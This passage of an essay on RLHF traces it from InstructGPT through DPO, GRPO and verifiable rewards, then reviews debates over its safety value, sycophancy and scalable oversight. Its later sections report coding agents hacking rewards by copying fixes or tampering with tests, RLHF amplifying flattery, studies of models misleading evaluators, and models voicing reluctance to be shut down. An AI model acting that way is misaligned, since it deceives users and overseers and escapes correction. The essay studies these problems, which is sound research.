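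The reward model remained easy to exploit. When the team trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to their choices. The improvements also required thousands of hours of labeling, compared with an estimated five hours for 5,000 Atari comparisons, and about 320 GPU-days to train the larger policy.

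### The same recipe for general instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost anything a user might ask for. Their prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, which extends the 2019 idea of showing four texts.

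The resulting models are called InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues had worried about testing a model on the same pool of people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked labelers who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labelers. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in next-token prediction. Summarization researchers had used a similar mixture in 2017, with ROUGE as the reward.

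### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy π\* under a KL penalty, which also gives the reward in terms of that policy:

r(x, y) = β ln [π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Here ρ is again the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Z is difficult to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B becomes

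P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [ln (π(A|x)/ρ(A|x)) − ln (π(B|x)/ρ(B|x))])).

Training adjusts the policy itself until these predictions fit people's choices. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved the probability of B. With β = 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose A 80 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, it predicts only 53 percent, so the policy must move much further from its starting point to fit the same choice.

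*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DPO as a simplification of RLHF that turns preferences directly into a supervised loss. The drawback is that the policy generates no text during training. As in the offline experiments, it learns only from the pairs in its dataset, and it may never have produced those texts itself. Researchers can collect new pairs from the improved policy and repeat the process. They are still studying how this iterative approach differs from training on a fixed dataset, as in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026).

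DPO is convenient for small jobs. OpenAI offers it to customers as a service. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs, repeated three times.

### Reward models that reason in text

Detailed evidence about large systems in 2026 comes mainly from companies that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training. Two of the fullest accounts are *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Both companies still use reward models where no program can check an answer, but these no longer resemble the reward models of 2019, which were language models with a final layer that output a number.

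A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgment, usually after some reasoning. NVIDIA's model reads two answers to the same prompt, scores each and ranks them. It can also judge by written principles, so the team can change what the policy is rewarded for without retraining the reward model. NVIDIA built it from the same large model it was training, because larger policies had increasingly exploited the weaknesses of smaller reward models. Many such cases remained even with reward models that reasoned. In 2022 OpenAI had used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, a combination that NVIDIA's experience suggests is risky.

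DeepSeek went further and made the policy its own judge. Ziegler and colleagues had tried and failed to make one network do both jobs. DeepSeek's model writes out its judgments, which is much closer to writing an answer than producing a score is, and DeepSeek also trains the judging by reinforcement learning. It reports robust scores from only a small, varied set of human annotations. The risk is that a policy and a judge with the same weights will have the same blind spots.

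*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a partial safeguard used in a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model also ranks its own answers by written rubrics, but the team kept updating the judge throughout training, using tasks with checkable results.

### PPO without the value network

In 2019 the policy network had a second output that gave PPO its estimate of the reward still to come. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network, as large as the policy, for this estimate because training a shared one could damage the policy's writing early on. The separate network worked better but took more memory.

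Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which both DeepSeek and NVIDIA use, needs no such network. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

NVIDIA samples 16 answers per prompt. If four are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can change the policy. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, the group provides no information, so the tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. For one round of training on competitive programming, NVIDIA dropped every problem its model had solved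 in all eight attempts, which left about 3,500.

KL divergence now has a second use, which is combining several models into one. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and programming, and then trains a single model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from them, measured on text the single model generates. In 2019 the KL penalty kept the policy close to a model it was supposed to improve on, whereas here the divergence is the whole objective and pulls the policy toward better models. NVIDIA uses a similar method. Its general model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 65.8 to 71.7 percent over two rounds of this training, close to the specialist's 72.5.

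### AI feedback and the timing of labels

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human judge. For example, *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, used Kimi K2.6, a later Moonshot model, to score each piece of reasoning from 0 to 1 on how specific its evidence was, how logically it proceeded, how well it supported the answer and how complete it was. Because a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis could score well, the researchers gave highly rated reasoning a bonus only if the final answer was also correct, and penalized it otherwise.

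AI feedback is cheap and fast, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it can pass on the judging model's biases. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), the team ran an RLHF stage with a publicly available reward model and collected no new human judgments. They took prompts from an older human preference dataset but did not use its preferences. They also penalized length. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that their reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it.

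AI judges also change the old choice between online and offline data. In 2019 that choice depended on whether people could label the policy's latest text quickly enough. A reward model or AI judge scores every new answer immediately, so the policy always trains on scores for its current writing. The judge itself can still fall out of date, so developers update it in rounds, much as OpenAI did in 2020. NVIDIA trains its chat specialist through several rounds of RLHF, looks for weaknesses after each, and gathers data to address them. The textbook therefore treats RLHF in commercial systems as a continuing process.

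The 2017 practice of averaging several reward models has influenced these designs less. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained three to ten versions of each reward model with different random seeds, but kept only the most accurate. NVIDIA responded to exploitation of its judge by making the judge larger and training it on more data.

### The return of environments and programmed rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program, such as one that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method otherwise keeps the objective of RLHF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls the method the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents.

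DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, helped establish the approach. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek rewarded an early version only for correct answers and the right format, and avoided neural reward models because it found that the model might exploit them during large-scale training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, adds that a program gives the same score every time at almost no cost, and advises developers to make tasks checkable if they can.

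Mathematics problems with checkable answers keep the form of the 2019 tasks, in which the model receives one prompt, writes one text and gets one score. Agent training resembles the earlier control tasks much more closely. In NVIDIA's training for software work, the model receives a code repository with a bug, then runs commands, reads their output and edits files until it submits a fix.

| | Q\*bert with the game score | Summarizing in 2019 | NVIDIA's coding agent |
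|---|---|---|---|
| Action | joystick move | next token | command or edit, written as tokens |
| What comes back | next screen | nothing | output of the command |
| Length | up to thousands of steps | up to 75 tokens | up to 200 turns |
| Reward | change in score | reward model's score | whether hidden tests pass |

The middle column now differs from the others, because the coding agent's next input depends on how a computer responds. Building environments for such agents has become a large part of the work. DeepSeek says one cluster of its system runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once.

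Programmed rewards can also measure partial success. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes research tasks in which an agent has to improve some existing code. If b is the code's original result, t the target and m the agent's result, the reward is

R = (m − b) / (t − b),

cut off at 0 and 1. An agent that raises a program's accuracy from 70 to 76 percent when the target is 80 earns 0.6.

The problem of deciding which step deserves credit has also returned. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes sessions with many messages and commands but a single reward at the end, which training applies equally to every part. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that a uniform reward cannot separate a useful step from a redundant or mistaken one. The Atari reward model handled this better because it scored every step.

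Rewarding steps separately is difficult without a game score. While developing R1, DeepSeek tried learned rewards for individual reasoning steps but abandoned them. It was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the policy could exploit the reward model. *PivotRL* (2026) instead uses programs to check selected turns of an agent's work, and NVIDIA adopted the method for several of its specialist models.

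A reward computed by a program can still be hacked, as CoastRunners had shown in 2016. A coding agent might find the official fix in the repository's history and copy it, so NVIDIA deleted the later history and blocked commands that could download it again. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the Atari score for much the same reason. *Intern-S2-Preview* also lists tampering with the tests as a danger, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking the common failure of this kind of training.

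Long sessions can also go wrong in ways that recall the Pong agents' endless rallies. The K2-Horizon team found a recorded session in which an agent issued the same useless command 819 times, with new reasoning on every turn. Each turn looked fine by itself, but a check caught the session because the agent's terminal never showed anything new.

### Where human preferences remain

Developers still rely on preferences mainly for open-ended conversation, because no program can test whether advice is helpful or an explanation is clear. NVIDIA trains a specialist chat model with RLHF. It also mixes RLHF data into the training for following instructions and getting facts right, so that the model doesn't overfit the automatic checks and lose the qualities people like.

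For many professional tasks, a program can check only part of the result. NVIDIA, for example, trains another specialist model to produce spreadsheets, reports and similar files from source documents. A program can check some of the numbers, but the files also have to satisfy a human evaluator or an AI standing in for one.

Preferences can matter even when a task's success can be fully checked. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) observes that agent training has focused on task completion, although two users who make the same request may want different plans. Its method adds a reward model for each user's preferences to the usual reward for success.

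## Did the move to language help alignment?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF. Some people in AI safety thought the work had done more harm than good, because they believed it had sped up AI development by making AI more useful and profitable, and had left the most dangerous problems unsolved. Several of them argued with him in the comments, especially Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for such discussions.

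### Starting with the simple method

Christiano mainly argued that researchers make little progress on hard alignment problems until someone has built the basic solutions. Few people will work on a predicted failure of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure. There are theoretical reasons to expect training on human approval to go wrong eventually, but they give little idea of when or how, and Christiano thought safety researchers were taking weak arguments too seriously. He added that much of the earlier alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF already solves. That research is needed only if human feedback is too expensive, so it was worth finding out whether it is.

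He also argued that debate and recursive reward modeling need the same machinery. Irving had given an example in his 2022 interview with Filan. At DeepMind, his team trained one language model to write questions that would make another misbehave, and used a classifier to check whether the questions had worked. They reused their RLHF code, replaced the learned reward with the classifier's score, and, as far as Irving remembered, changed almost nothing else. He considered this a very primitive version of the self-play in debate.

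Christiano thought the most compelling argument that the work had little impact concerned its timing. He conceded that most of the follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3 and started working only with later models, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on ideas better suited to small models. The argument is strong, given how far he had underestimated the size of model that debate would need.

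Another argument that the move to language helped alignment has weakened over time. Some safety researchers had hoped that human feedback would draw AI companies away from fully automated rewards, such as those for winning games or proving theorems. The companies adopted human feedback but have since returned to automated rewards for reasoning and agents.

### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Habryka thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, and that ChatGPT's success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. When UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

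Christiano replied that the public had underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and ordinary users could chat with it directly, whereas OpenAI had offered GPT-3 mainly to developers. The underlying model had also improved. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

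Two OpenAI models offer a partial test. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that reviewers rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A developer who used the models most days reported a big step from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. But 002 was built on a newer pretrained model than the original GPT-3, and it had already learned from human ratings. Comparing 002 with 003 therefore shows, at best, what reinforcement learning added, which is only part of what human feedback added. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI changed the training, the interface and the price at once.

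In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, a model trained on human feedback did better than a supervised model ten times its size, which counts somewhat against Christiano's view. Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in February 2023 that he called it economically unviable. One commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Another thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not.

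A third commenter suggested that reinforcement learning does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones, which matter a great deal to companies deciding whether to release a product. This view fits the scattered evidence better than either main position, though nobody in the exchange had a clean comparison.

### What would have happened anyway

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about money than it first appeared. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside large technology companies. His $10 billion was therefore an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was willing to accept. They disagreed more about time. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Since Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, his figures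 imply that RLHF brought advanced AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

Christiano's best-known estimate is that his own part in RLHF and in OpenAI's early language models between 2017 and 2020 shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days. He called this a wild guess, and it doesn't measure whether the move to language helped alignment.

All these figures depend on what other people would have done. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team, which he thought had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Schulman worked on reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano. The only other capabilities-focused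 laboratory he knew to have its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. DeepMind also had a system, but Irving had come there from OpenAI.

Work outside these companies is better evidence. By September 2019, when OpenAI published its first text paper, Kreutzer's and Böhm's groups had each trained text systems on rewards learned from human ratings. Researchers would almost certainly have kept pursuing the basic idea without OpenAI's safety team. It is much less certain that another group would have turned it into a general assistant by 2022. Christiano answered that if nobody had, cruder methods would probably have worked about as well.

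He was more interested in the criticism that people motivated by safety had helped train language models in the first place. That criticism is more relevant to the move to language than the one about RLHF, since OpenAI's safety researchers had trained the larger versions of GPT-2. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had written a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI" in early 2019. An estimate of a few days for Christiano alone leaves out whatever Irving, Amodei and the others contributed.

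Christiano also doubted that delay was worth much. He thought that if companies held back from making models useful, people would underestimate the models for longer, and progress would then come more abruptly. He also expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones, and thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race, because he expected regulation to be much harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to competing. By 2026 Irving thought the right time to slow down had already passed, which, if true, means that even a few weeks lost in 2022 were valuable.

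### Irving's trade-off

When Filan asked Irving in 2022 whether research on overseeing AI was close to ordinary capabilities research, Irving mostly agreed. A method that turns a weak human signal into good performance on a hard task makes AI more capable, whatever its inventors intended. Irving said it was fair to see a risk that this work would accelerate AGI.

Irving accepted the risk because he thought two problems needed solving: getting a model to explain itself honestly, and making the explanation useful to a person who can check only a small part of it. Even an honest model that has read 100 terabytes of data before answering has to pick out the few points that would change the person's mind. Irving worked on the second problem and did not think solving the first would also solve it. He argued that the work would help human understanding keep pace with the models, so his defense depends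 on whether oversight has kept pace.

### Rewarding what looks good

Critics also argued that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to stop doing things that look bad but leaves any bad behavior that looks fine. Developers may then feel safe and stop looking for a deeper fix.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also train a model with a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model fooling its overseer. He thought it was far too optimistic to expect visible faults to force companies to address the underlying problems, because they would find some other superficial fix.

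His reply works for researchers who look for hidden problems, but less well for a company with a product to release. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) distinguished between using RLHF to study alignment and using it to align deployed systems, and concentrated on the second. They pointed out that developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results. The test then shares the training's weaknesses, as happened in 2019 when OpenAI's labelers approved of copied summaries.

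Casper and colleagues sorted the method's problems into tractable ones and fundamental ones, which no form of RLHF could fully overcome. They counted careless labelers as a tractable problem, and they counted people's difficulty judging hard tasks and models' ability to mislead them as fundamental ones. In one experiment they cited, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

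A reward model can learn the wrong preference even when people compare answers carefully. In an example from the same survey, answers of type A are always worth 1, and people recognize this. Answers of type B are worth 10, but people see their value only 40 percent of the time and otherwise rate them at 0. People therefore prefer A in 60 percent of comparisons, although they rate B at 4 on average, and a reward model fitted to the comparisons will favor A.

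Casper and colleagues concluded that RLHF is useful but not a complete framework for safe AI, and recommended combining several safety measures that fail in different ways. Christiano would not have objected to much of this, because he had expected simple human feedback to fail eventually, and he warned against treating every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment.

Training can also suppress a fault in one setting but leave it in another. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Sparrow mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at not saying racist things. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote horrible racist poems.

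Some critics preferred language models that only predicted text, which they thought would be easier to understand. Christiano doubted that such a predictor would be safer than an equally useful model trained with RLHF, though he was unsure. The evidence against RLHF was also weaker than it looked. One often-cited demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers oddly uniform used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that models trained with RLHF said they did not want to be shut down, but its large pretrained models gave similar answers without RLHF.

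### Flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the clearest case of models learning to please their judges. In 2023 Casper and colleagues wrote that RLHF could make sycophancy worse, but that it was unclear how much RLHF contributed to it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users so much that it became unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

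Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias in people's choices becomes a larger bias in the model. They started with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. If a model agrees with a user's mistake 30 percent of the time before training, and the reward model gives agreement a 1 and correction a 0, the best policy agrees 54 percent of the time with β = 1 and 76 percent with a weaker penalty of β = 0.5. If correction gets the 1 instead, the rate falls to 14 percent with β = 1. Training can therefore make a model more honest or more flattering, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

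To find out whether reward models favor agreement or correction in practice, researchers took questions from standard tests and added a user's wrong belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

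They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, flattery became more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and less common on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised counterpart. This is good evidence that preference training can cause flattery, although the reward model scored correction higher on most of the questions.

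The bias toward flattery probably starts with the people who compare answers, who may find agreement kinder or share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that flattery is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answers. That would be a particular concern for companies that train on their users' ratings. Shapira and colleagues also cite OpenAI's explanation for such lapses, that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

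They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a mistake. In the example above, a penalty of 1 brings agreement back to 30 percent. But the training program has to detect agreement, which can be subtle, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's errors too. The penalty also only keeps training from increasing flattery, without reducing what was there before.

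### Do models learn to mislead?

Training may make wrong answers more convincing, which is more worrying than flattery that tells users what they already believe. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported this effect in people who had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent on questions about a text and from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming problems, while the model got no better at the tasks.

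These figures now look unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, and might explain much of the result. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll had also helped write the 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations, so was not inclined to defend the method. They also note that the reward for programming came from running the two easiest tests for each problem, so that experiment did not test training on human judgments.

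Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the experiments, so the question remains open. They accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems. The evidence for flattery is much stronger than the evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive careful judges.

### Has scalable oversight arrived?

OpenAI's researchers turned to language largely to build debate and amplification. In 2022, four years after proposing debate, Irving told Filan that he had not yet built the full debate system, with long arguments over many rounds. He was confident that models would come to criticize their own work, but much less sure about the rest.

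That prediction has come true. DeepSeek's policy, for example, now evaluates its own answers. But Irving, who by 2026 was chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment organization, told 80,000 Hours that none of the methods in use is known to work at scale. People can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but when models debate each other, their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns.

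In experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, Beth Barnes found a problem that longer debates would not remove. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. Barnes and her colleagues found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop them, then found one they could not fix. The dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. If the honest debater said that something was wrong somewhere, the dishonest one would answer that an opponent who really knew of a flaw could point to it.

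Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It undermines the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least for debaters of limited ability. Irving said nobody has a good solution and that amplification and other forms of scalable oversight could run into the same problem. So the move to language let researchers test these ideas on real arguments and find an obstacle they would probably have missed with digit images, but it has not yet produced the reliable supervision they wanted.

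Irving's present view also counts against Christiano's case for solving problems one at a time. He recalled that DeepMind sometimes trained versions of its Go program AlphaGo that seemed superhuman when they played against themselves and then lost badly to a person. The team noticed, changed something and tried again. A company whose training method produces a weak model can do the same, but if the method produces a superintelligent model with bad aims, the company may not get a second attempt. He added that companies have tried very hard to eliminate reward hacking, but the models they release still do it.

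Irving and Amodei disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behavior would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere around human ability, beyond which earlier results might not apply. Resolution is therefore putting much of its effort into mathematical models of systems that do not exist yet, alongside small experiments. In 2018 Irving wanted to move beyond toy models and try debate in real language. He still expects scalable oversight to be part of any solution, but he now thinks that experiments on today's language models cannot settle whether it will work.
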